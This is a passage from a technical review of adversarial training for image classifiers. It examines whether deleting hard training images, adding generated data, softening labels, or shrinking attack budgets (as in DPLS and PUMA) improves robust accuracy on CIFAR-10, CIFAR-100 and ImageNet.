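Unbalanced deletion raised robust accuracy under A³ by 0.17 to 0.56 points, depending on the score. Balanced deletion changed it by −0.11 to +0.14 points, so almost no gain remained. Clean accuracy still fell, by about half a point with the consistency score and nearly 2 points with each of the others.

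Lee and colleagues conclude that the harmful images are concentrated in certain classes, so balancing the deletions across classes spares some of them and removes harmless images instead. They may be right, but the gain could also come from the changed class frequencies alone, regardless of which images are deleted. A simple control to separate the two explanations would delete the same number of images from each class, but choose them at random. For example, if the 5,000 hardest images include 1,200 cats and 100 trucks, the control would delete 1,200 random cats and 100 random trucks. If robust accuracy rises as much as before, the difficulty of the deleted images contributed little to the gain.

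A fair test would therefore need at least three networks: one trained on all the images, one trained with the hard images removed, and one trained with the same number of random images removed from the same classes. The researcher would choose the best epoch on separate validation images and test each network at 8/255 with AutoAttack or A³. Each network would also need several training runs. In the TRADES experiments of Ramesh and colleagues, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points between runs. Some of the gains that Lee and colleagues report are about that size, and they give no measure of spread.

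Such a test is feasible. At the speed Lee and colleagues report for their large network, training three networks five times each, for 110 epochs per run, would take about 16 days on a single GPU. Dong and colleagues' experiments come closest to this design, with a full-data network, random deletion, early stopping and AutoAttack. Robust accuracy rose by about 0.1 points with PGD training and roughly 1 point with TRADES, while clean accuracy fell by 1.7 and 3.6 points respectively.

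### Whether the trade-off disappears on easy images

Dong and colleagues go further, concluding that the trade-off is prominent only when the training set contains hard images. They measure the trade-off by training two networks on the same images, one normally and one adversarially, and subtracting the second's clean accuracy from the first's. This gap shrank as they deleted more hard images, whereas random deletion kept it the same or widened it. When they trained on only the easiest 10% of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, the two networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images, and for PGD training on the two CIFAR sets the gap became negative.

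However, a gap can close either because adversarial training improves or because ordinary training gets worse. Ramesh and colleagues used the same easy and random subsets for both kinds of training, so their experiments can show which happened. The table gives clean accuracy, with TRADES at 8/255 as the adversarial method.

| Images kept | Random: ordinary | Random: TRADES | Gap | Easiest: ordinary | Easiest: TRADES | Gap |
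|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 93.30% | 78.07% | 15.2 | 89.57% | 79.45% | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 84.56% | 66.94% | 17.6 | 77.40% | 68.05% | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 58.73% | 50.12% | 8.6 | 57.95% | 48.77% | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 73.76% | 47.54% | 26.2 | 72.01% | 50.25% | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 55.06% | 34.72% | 20.3 | 53.12% | 39.12% | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 23.97% | 19.84% | 4.1 | 22.60% | 22.23% | 0.4 |

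With 20% of CIFAR-10 kept, choosing easy images instead of random ones narrowed the clean accuracy gap between ordinary training and TRADES by 8.3 points. Ordinary training got worse by 7.2 points, while TRADES improved by only 1.1. With 20% of CIFAR-100 kept, the gap narrowed by 6.3 points, with 4.4 points coming from improvement in TRADES. So hard images do lower the clean accuracy of adversarial training, especially on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the trade-off shrinks mainly because ordinary training loses images it could have used.

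The gap also persisted on CIFAR-10, where it stayed between 9 and 10 points for every easy subset, however small. Lee and colleagues, using a larger network and PGD training at 8/255, found a gap of about 17 points with the 10,000 easiest images. These groups used different scores and training schedules from Dong and colleagues, and Ramesh and colleagues trained their ordinary networks three times as long as their TRADES networks, so the exact size of the gap means little.

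Difficulty is still linked to the trade-off. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the gap between ordinary and adversarial training was nearly 58 points on the 10,000 hardest images. But a small gap can occur because both networks are inaccurate. With 5% of CIFAR-100, neither kind of training reached 23% on the easy images. Someone deciding whether to train adversarially also would not restrict the ordinary network to the same easy images. Ordinary training on a random 60% of CIFAR-10 reached 93.30% clean accuracy, 25 points more than TRADES on the easiest fifth.

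## How the result changes with large and generated training sets

Most deletion experiments with adversarial training started from the original training sets, such as CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard had also trained on 300 million generated images. Larger training sets have raised both clean and robust accuracy, and with them, deleting hard images no longer seems to improve robustness.

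### Why robust learning needs more examples

An accurate and robust classifier can exist and still be much harder to learn than a merely accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a model with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta^\star$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The vector $\theta^\star$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The learner multiplies each of its $n$ examples by its label and takes the average,

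$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,$$

then classifies a new example $x$ by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$.

Each weight in $\hat w$ is the true mean plus a random error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. On an unaltered example these errors mostly cancel, because about as many raise the sum $\hat w\cdot x$ as lower it. An attacker who can change each entry of $x$ by $\epsilon$ can shift the sum in the harmful direction by $\epsilon$ times the total absolute value of the weights. The errors make the weights larger in absolute value on average, so they increase this shift.

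With $d=10{,}000$, entries of $\theta^\star$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, $\sigma=6$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the accuracies are approximately:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The difference grows with the number of dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. One example is still enough for a clean error of at most 1%, but the same learner needs a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ to bring its robust error down to 1%. No other algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer. Going from 10,000 dimensions to a million therefore multiplies the number of examples needed for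 robust accuracy by roughly ten, while clean accuracy still needs only one.

Clean and robust accuracy stop conflicting here once the learner has enough examples, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues they conflict no matter how many it has.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the data distribution. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every number is $+1$ or $-1$, much like the nearly black or white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any attack that changes each number by less than 1, so it needs no more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. Adding this step also greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed for robustness on MNIST. Colour photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so rounding would destroy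 much of the picture. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with fewer training examples than robust accuracy did.

### Adding unlabelled photographs

Robustness requires a network to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an image, and nobody needs the image's label to check that. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, therefore tried to supply the missing data without labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

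1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Let this network label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on all the images with a robust method such as TRADES.

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, this procedure needs only as many true labels as ordinary learning does. It needs as many unlabelled examples, within a constant factor, as robust learning would need labelled ones. Wrongly guessed labels do little harm. If 80% of the guesses are right, the average of label times example is about $0.8\,\theta^\star-0.2\,\theta^\star=0.6\,\theta^\star$ plus noise that shrinks as the set grows. This average is shorter than $\theta^\star$ but points in nearly the same direction, and a linear classifier uses only the direction.

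Irrelevant images increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only half the unlabelled images are relevant to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant images, and so four times as many in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used an image classifier to pick 500,000 suitable pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10's images. Compared with TRADES without the additional pictures, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%, and robust accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%. RobustBench reports lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack but a similar gain, from 53.08% to 59.53%. Adversarial training was still necessary, because ordinary self-training on the same pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy.

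In an experiment on SVHN, labels for the extra training images made little difference. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the data set's 531,000 extra images. Robust self-training with these images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

### Adding generated images

Large collections of suitable photographs aren't always available. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, generated additional images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model had learned only from that dataset's training images.

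They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with TRADES for 400 epochs. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, typically 15,000 original and 35,000 generated. With a larger generated set, the network therefore saw each generated image less often, but training was no longer. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, final epoch |
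|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Even 50,000 generated images raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points and clean accuracy by 1.6. Lee and colleagues gained about as much robust accuracy by deleting the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10, but they lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but a million generated images raised robust accuracy several times as much as any deletion did at this budget.

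Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 generated images. With 20 million, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy at the best epoch from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered that accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

The gain is surprising, because a generator trained only on the 50,000 original images can't add information that those images lack. The generated images probably help by making memorization harder. As Wang and colleagues added more of them, their networks correctly classified fewer attacked training images but more attacked test images. They infer that the generated set includes images that are hard to classify robustly and that these images improve robustness, which is difficult to reconcile with a general rule that hard images do harm.

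The quality of the generated images matters too. Wang and colleagues measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. A million images made in five steps had an FID of 35.54 but still gave better results than using no generated images, with 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID fell to 1.82 and the accuracies rose to 91.12% and 63.35%.

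Generated images shift the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but do not eliminate it. With a million generated images, raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Weights above 5 lowered clean accuracy further without improving robustness.

### The current leaders

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach can go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the resulting loss. For perfect images, one of the formulas is

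$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ stays the same. In the full version, poorer images raise both $B$ and $E$.

The formulas showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their training sets. A network less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues' best one, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for theirs. The best way to use additional computation also depends on image quality. According to the fits, the best use of ten times as much computation is to train a larger network on about 2.7 times as many images if they come from a good generator, but only 1.9 times as many if they come from the poorest one.

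Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, and Wang and colleagues' largest ranks first for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, the table gives the average of 30 networks on the leaderboard, which Bunzel (2026) calculated in *VanillaBench*.

| Data set and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |
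| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.67% | 32.55 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | average of 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 26.43 |

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard, a difference of 43 points. The difference has therefore roughly halved since 2018, and both accuracies have risen. Progress on CIFAR-10 has since slowed, at least on the leaderboard, where the leading entry in April 2026 dated from 2024. MeanSparse, a modified version of the leading network, has a higher accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack designed for it lowers this to 73.10%.

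Robust networks lose some clean accuracy compared with ordinary ones. The leader's 93.68% is only about a point below the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but this comparison understates the loss because the leader is a larger network trained on hundreds of millions more images. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture wherever published figures existed. The robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, though these averages include many older networks. Bunzel also compared the ten most robust networks on each data set with the best ordinary network of any design, and found average gaps of 5.9, 21.2 and 13.1 points, respectively. These gaps overstate the loss from adversarial training itself, because some of the difference comes from better architectures.

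More data alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their fits that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. They extrapolate from networks trained with at least a billion times less computation, so the exact figure is unreliable.

People may face a similar limit. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the leading network had misclassified. Assuming they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. From their answers and GPT-4's, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that the labelled object was no longer recognizable in 727 of the images. Some were blurred, and others clearly showed something else.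 Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

The panel had only three researchers, but the finding qualifies the earlier conclusion that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change an image's true class. An attack on a highly robust network may change the true class of about 7% of the test images. Bartoldson and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that attacks during training change the true class of some images, so the network trains on wrong labels.

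### Deletion when data is plentiful

Wrong labels of this kind affect which images are worth deleting, as a linear model shows. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses the linear experiment described earlier, in which a "student" classifier learns the fixed rule of a "teacher" and hard examples lie close to the teacher's boundary. The ratio $\alpha=P/N$ measures how plentiful the data is, where $P$ is the number of examples and $N$ is how many numbers make up each one.

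Without deletion, the student's error falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so halving it takes twice as many examples. The error falls slowly because most new examples lie far from the boundary, where the student already classifies correctly. Deleting these easy examples avoids this waste, but when data is scarce, it is better to delete the hard ones.

The benefit of deleting easy examples also depends on how many the researcher deletes. If the researcher always keeps the same share, the error eventually falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$ again. If the researcher deletes a larger share as the original set grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, so that each halving of the error takes the same number of additional examples. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch from easy to hard images with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

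Those results are for training without attacks, but Maroto and Frossard also repeated the linear experiment with a student that trains on attacked examples. Each example has 200 numbers, and the attack can change each of them by up to $\epsilon$. The teacher uses only the first number, $x_1$, so the margin is $|x_1|$. Once the student has roughly learned the rule, the attack pushes $x_1$ towards zero. If the margin is smaller than $\epsilon$, the example can cross the true boundary but keep its old label, so the student trains on a wrong label.

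Suppose there are 10,000 examples and $\epsilon=0.01$. Since $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, about 80 examples have a margin below 0.01.

| Deleted | Examples left | Share the attack can push over the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| easiest 80% | 2,000 | 4% |
| easiest 95% | 500 | 16% |
| hardest 5% | 9,500 | 0% |

Deleting easy examples leaves all 80 potentially mislabelled ones in a much smaller set. In Maroto and Frossard's experiments at $\epsilon=0.01$, this strategy did worse than deleting nothing when the data set was large and the deleted share was high, although it had been the best strategy without attacks. Deleting the hardest examples removes the wrong labels, but when data was plentiful it did about as well as deleting nothing, or worse, presumably because it also removes the correctly labelled examples that locate the boundary most precisely.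 The best strategy was to delete both the easiest examples and those whose margin was below $\epsilon$, which restored the exponential fall in error.

The experiment measured how closely the student's weights matched the teacher's, not the student's accuracy under attack. In this set-up the two are closely related, since any weight on the other 199 numbers gives the attacker another way to change the answer. A bigger limitation is that the researcher knows every example's true margin, which nobody knows for a photograph.

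### Deletion with a million generated images

Maroto and Frossard then tested deletion on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images added. They trained ResNet-18 networks using the method of Wang and colleagues, and ranked images by how often an adversarially trained network had misclassified them. The "hardest" images are the 12% that network got wrong in every epoch, and the "easiest" are the 22% it got wrong in fewer than 2% of epochs.

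| Deleted | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (C&W attack) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 87.87% ± 0.10 | 58.57% ± 0.08 |
| random 22% | 87.64% ± 0.04 | 58.27% ± 0.05 |
| hardest 12% | 86.05% ± 0.10 | 58.40% ± 0.19 |
| easiest 22% | 88.87% ± 0.10 | 57.40% ± 0.17 |
| easiest 22% and hardest 12% | 87.13% ± 0.10 | 58.39% ± 0.22 |

Deleting the hardest images lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and did not improve robustness. Robust accuracy fell by 0.17 points, which is less than the variation between runs, so the earlier gain disappeared but these figures don't establish a loss. The experiment also had no control with a random 12% of images deleted. Maroto and Frossard's larger deletions are stronger evidence that removing hard images can reduce robustness. The more hard images they removed, the further robust accuracy at the end of training fell below that of networks trained after random deletion.

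Deleting the easiest images raised clean accuracy by a point and lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points, so choosing between deleting hard and easy images still involves a trade-off in the larger set. Deleting both the hardest and the easiest images removed about a third of the data and gave results close to deleting a random 22%. This is a useful reduction in data, but the improvement was much larger in the linear model. Maroto and Frossard think the difference arose because many of the hardest 12% would not have crossed the true boundary under attack, so deleting them discarded correct and informative examples.

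During the first 100 to 150 epochs, deleting hard images still gave higher robust accuracy than random deletion. Maroto and Frossard suggest that the network had not yet seen enough new images, but their training schedule doesn't fit this explanation well. Each epoch draws 35,000 of the million generated images at random, so after 100 epochs (3.5 million draws) the network should have seen about 97% of them at least once. The early advantage may instead mean that easy images help a network most while it is still learning the rough outlines of the classes.

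A more likely reason why deletion no longer helps at the end is that robust overfitting has disappeared. On the original CIFAR-10, hard images were most harmful late in training, when the network fitted them exactly. Over 400 epochs, a network in this experiment sees each generated image about 14 times on average, so it has less opportunity to memorize one. It sees each original photograph about 120 times, but these make up only 30% of what it trains on. If deletion and additional data both work by limiting memorization, deletion should add little once data is plentiful.

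This result is somewhat uncertain because Maroto and Frossard tested robustness only with the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which follows the gradient of a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. On the original CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues found that PGD, another gradient-based attack, overestimated robustness by about 2 points more for networks trained on hard images than for networks trained without them. If C&W made even a quarter of that error here, the small loss in robustness from deleting the hardest 12% of images would become a gain, so the experiment needs to be repeated with AutoAttack.

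The generated images had probably also been filtered. To obtain a million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top fifth of every class. If Maroto and Frossard used the same procedure, the images with the lowest classifier confidence had been removed before they deleted any, and deletion might have helped more in an unfiltered set. The filter may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues did not use it for sets larger than a million, and five million unfiltered images gave slightly higher robust accuracy than the filtered million (64.05% against 63.35%). However, the sets also differed in size, so this comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

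Maroto and Frossard propose having generators produce images close to the decision boundary. Such images would be informative, but an attack could also push more of them into another class. Their training method, PUMA, therefore uses a smaller attack budget for images with small margins instead of deleting them.

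## Keeping hard images but training on them less strictly

Adversarial training requires a network to learn each image's label and to give that label to every altered version within the perturbation budget. Deleting a hard image removes both requirements for that image. A developer can instead keep the image and relax the requirements by using a softer label or a smaller perturbation. If hard images do harm mainly when a network fits them exactly, this could preserve their contribution to clean accuracy.

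### Softer labels

Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary label smoothing, with a target of 0.9, to the hardest images only. Robust accuracy rose about as much as with deletion, and clean accuracy fell less. They still had to decide how many images to treat as hard, so they developed difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which needs no cut-off.

1. Adversarial training runs as usual until epoch 90. The program counts how often the network misclassifies each unaltered training image.
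2. It rescales the counts so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The result is the image's difficulty, $S_i$.
3. The correct class gets the target $t_i=1-(1-\lambda)S_i$, and the other classes share the remainder equally. The constant $\lambda$ is the target for the hardest image, 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
4. Training on attacked images continues with the new labels.

Suppose the network always got the easiest images right and the hardest ones wrong. A truck image that it misclassified in 9 of the 90 epochs has a difficulty of 0.1, so its target is 0.95 for "truck" and about 0.006 for each of the other nine classes. A blurred cat image that it misclassified in 72 epochs has a difficulty of 0.8, so its target is 0.6 for "cat" and about 0.044 for each other class.

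Softening a label has a different effect from giving the image less weight in the loss. With cross-entropy loss, a training step pushes the correct class's score up in proportion to $t-p$, the target minus the network's current probability for that class. The table shows this push for the blurred cat.

| Treatment of the blurred cat | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
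| Loss multiplied by 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Target of 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training with a smaller weight still pushes the probability of "cat" towards 1, but more slowly. A softer label of 0.6 changes the target, so training lowers the probability if it rises above 0.6, and the network can learn that the picture is probably a cat without becoming certain.

Lee and colleagues compared these treatments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measuring robust accuracy with A³. Uniform label smoothing gave every image a target of 0.9, close to the average target under DPLS.

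| Treatment | PGD: clean | PGD: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 87.19% | 51.80% | 85.66% | 54.08% |
| Hardest 10% deleted | 86.44% | 52.56% | 84.07% | 54.64% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 86.32% | 54.02% |
| Loss weighted by difficulty | 86.10% | 53.20% | 84.63% | 54.88% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 85.36% | 55.19% |

With PGD training, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and barely changed clean accuracy. Uniform smoothing raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, so it matters which images get the softer labels. DPLS also gave higher robust accuracy than deletion on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, with both training methods. Across all four data sets, its advantage was 0.6 to 1.6 points.

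DPLS lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points on STL-10 with either training method and by 0.3 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, but raised it by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 with TRADES. In a longer run of 200 epochs with PGD training, DPLS reached 86.17% clean and 53.98% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was a point lower than that of the network with ordinary labels. (The figures for that network are the same as in the 110-epoch comparison, so part of the difference may come from the longer training.) At 2/255, where deletion had lowered both accuracies on CIFAR-10, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points with PGD training and 0.5 with TRADES, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 and 0.4 points respectively.

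Estimating an image's difficulty well takes enough training time. When Lee and colleagues softened the labels after only 10 epochs, clean accuracy with PGD training fell to 84.13%. When they restarted training from the beginning, using difficulties from a 90-epoch run, clean accuracy was 86.62%. Most of the accuracy lost in the early version therefore probably came from poor difficulty estimates, and relatively little from using soft labels early.

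The gain from deletion may have come partly from changed class frequencies. This objection applies less to DPLS, which removes no images. With PGD training, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points on the five classes with the most hard images and by 1.0 point on the other five.

Soft labels can also make a network look more robust than it is, by leaving gradient-based attacks little useful gradient. On SVHN with PGD training, the DPLS network scored 76.53% under PGD but only 42.01% under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but point out that DPLS still improved accuracy under A³. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks with RayS, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels. DPLS also gained under RayS, by 1.0 point with PGD training (less than half its gain under A³) and by 1.3 points with TRADES.

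The theoretical argument for proportional softening is weaker than the experiments. In the linear model of Lee and colleagues, an image with target $\lambda_i$ adds $(2\lambda_i-1)(\alpha_i\eta-\epsilon)$ to the weight of the robust feature and $(2\lambda_i-1)(\gamma_i\eta-\epsilon)$ to the weight of the memorization feature, up to a common factor, where $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$ measure how strongly the image shows each feature. Lee and colleagues look for targets between 0.5 and 1 that maximize the first weight minus the second, and conclude that the best target is proportional to $\alpha_i$. But this difference is linear in each target, so it is largest at one end of the range, at 1 if $\alpha_i>\gamma_i$ and at 0.5 if $\alpha_i<\gamma_i$. With two classes, a target of 0.5 contributes nothing, which is the same as deleting the image. The model therefore supports deletion with a well-chosen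 cut-off, and only the experiments favour softening the labels gradually.

Labels can also soften as training proceeds. In self-adaptive training, each image's target mixes its label with a running average of the network's predictions. Liu and colleagues found that, on hard images, the predictions of networks trained this way matched the adaptive targets much more often than the true labels. They adapted the idea to a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch. On CIFAR-10, adaptive targets raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 51.17%, while giving hard images less weight in the loss raised it only to 46.15%.

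Lee and colleagues tried both techniques in full PGD training. Adaptive targets raised robust accuracy from 51.81% to 52.87% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.75% to 86.04%. With weighting, the network reached only 25.91% clean accuracy. This scheme weights each image in proportion to the probability that the network assigns to the correct class under attack. Images that the network has not yet learned therefore get little weight, and it may never learn them, which could explain the low accuracy.

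### Smaller perturbations

A developer can instead leave the labels alone and weaken the attack on hard images. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the altered image. For example, an attack might start from the unaltered image and take up to ten steps of 2/255. The network may still classify a clear picture of a truck correctly after all ten steps, so training uses the full budget of 8/255. If the network misclassifies a blurred picture of a cat after two steps, that picture has changed by at most 4/255. As the network improves, it takes more steps to cause a misclassification, and the attacks become stronger.

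Stopping the attack early keeps it from pushing images deep into the region of another class, where the network would have to separate a mixture of images from both classes. It also saves computation. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* claims better clean accuracy than conventional adversarial training and competitive robust accuracy. In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the method had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than TRADES, which suggests that it trades some robustness for clean accuracy.

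Other methods adjust each image's budget over many epochs. Liu and colleagues found that one of them, instance-wise adversarial training, gave hard images smaller budgets. Such gradual adjustment works poorly with millions of generated images that the network sees only a few times each. Maroto and Frossard therefore compute the budgets before training starts. PUMA, the method they based on their linear experiment, works as follows:

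1. A robust network that someone has already trained serves as the margin model. DeepFool estimates each training image's distance to that network's decision boundary. If the network misclassifies the image, the margin counts as negative.
2. The developer deletes the images with the largest margins, which are the easiest.
3. Each remaining image gets the budget $\epsilon_i=\max(-\epsilon,\min(m_i,\epsilon))$, where $m_i$ is its margin and $\epsilon$ the normal budget.
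4. Adversarial training runs with these budgets.

With $\epsilon=8/255$, an image with a margin of 20/255 gets the full perturbation budget of 8/255, and one with a margin of 3/255 gets a budget of 3/255. A cat that the margin model misclassifies as a dog might have a margin of −5/255. Its budget is then also −5/255, so training changes its pixels by up to 5/255 in the direction that lowers the loss. This makes the image slightly easier for the network to classify as a cat. If the margin is −12/255, the change is capped at 8/255.

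Maroto and Frossard tested PUMA with a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a million generated images. Robust accuracy is again under the C&W attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, all images, full budget | 87.87% ± 0.10 | 58.57% ± 0.08 |
| Budgets set by margin, all images | 89.91% ± 0.14 | 58.18% ± 0.27 |
| Budgets set by margin, easiest 22% deleted | 90.65% ± 0.09 | 58.42% ± 0.02 |
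| The same, with a better-matched margin model | 91.37% ± 0.21 | 58.53% ± 0.36 |

The budgets account for 2.0 of the 3.5 points of clean accuracy gained, deletion for 0.7, and changing the margin model for another 0.7. The last row uses margins from a network trained on both the original photographs and the generated images, while the two rows above it use a network trained only on the originals. Robust accuracy barely changed.

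Another experiment compares weaker attacks directly with deletion. Maroto and Frossard used the same groups as in their deletion experiment, always removing the easiest 22% of the images and varying only how they treated the hardest 12%.

| Treatment of the hardest 12% | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 87.13% | 58.39% |
| Attacked with the full 8/255 | 88.87% | 57.40% |
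| Attacked with 1/255 | 89.70% | 57.87% |
| Budget set by margin | 90.66% | 58.15% |

Keeping the hardest images with attack budgets set by their margins gave 3.5 points more clean accuracy than deleting them, and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Extending these budgets to all the images changed almost nothing (90.67% clean and 58.15% robust accuracy), so nearly all the benefit came from the hardest 12%. This is the clearest evidence that such images can be useful to a robust network if it doesn't have to withstand full-strength attacks on them.

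PUMA worked best when the margin model had the same design and training data as the network being trained. Robust accuracy was lower with margins from more accurate and robust networks: 57.37% with a larger WideResNet-28 trained on the same million generated images, and 54.80% with a WideResNet-70 trained on 50 million. Maroto and Frossard attribute PUMA's benefit to fewer attacks that change an image's true class. If that is the reason, the margins from these networks should have worked better, because their boundaries should lie closer to the true one. Shrinking the budgets by a further 1/255, to allow for errors in the estimated margins, did not improve robustness either. PUMA may therefore work largely because its budgets match what the network being trained can fit.

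The results were less favourable on larger photographs. Maroto and Frossard assembled about 5.3 million images in 100 classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained a network on them, using each image once.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 38.28% | 14.56% |
| Budgets set by margin, all images | 43.69% | 13.05% |
| Budgets set by margin, easiest 10% deleted | 44.66% | 7.22% |

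More than 80% of these images had margins below 8/255, so fewer than 20% got the full budget. Deleting the 10% with the largest margins therefore removed over half of the images attacked at full strength during training, which probably explains why robustness collapsed. The TRADES network, which supplied the margins, also misclassified about 62% of the test images. If it misclassified training images about as often, most of them had negative budgets, and PUMA made them easier instead of attacking them, a treatment meant for only a minority of hard images.

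### Images that matter for accuracy and images that matter for robustness

Ge and colleagues keep the label and the attack budget and change how much a difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and attacked images counts. For each training image, they track a running average of the probability $p_y(x')$ that the network gives to the correct class under attack:

$$c^t=\alpha\,c^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_y(x'),$$

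where $t$ is the epoch and $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. They call the 30% of images with the lowest values "accuracy-crucial" and the 30% with the highest "robustness-crucial". The first group consists of images that are hard under attack, and many of them are difficult even for people.

To find out what each group of images contributes, the experiments varied the weights of the two terms in the TRADES loss, normally 1 for the label term and 6 for the robustness term. From epoch 50, when the learning rate first fell, each experiment changed one weight for one group and left everything else unchanged.

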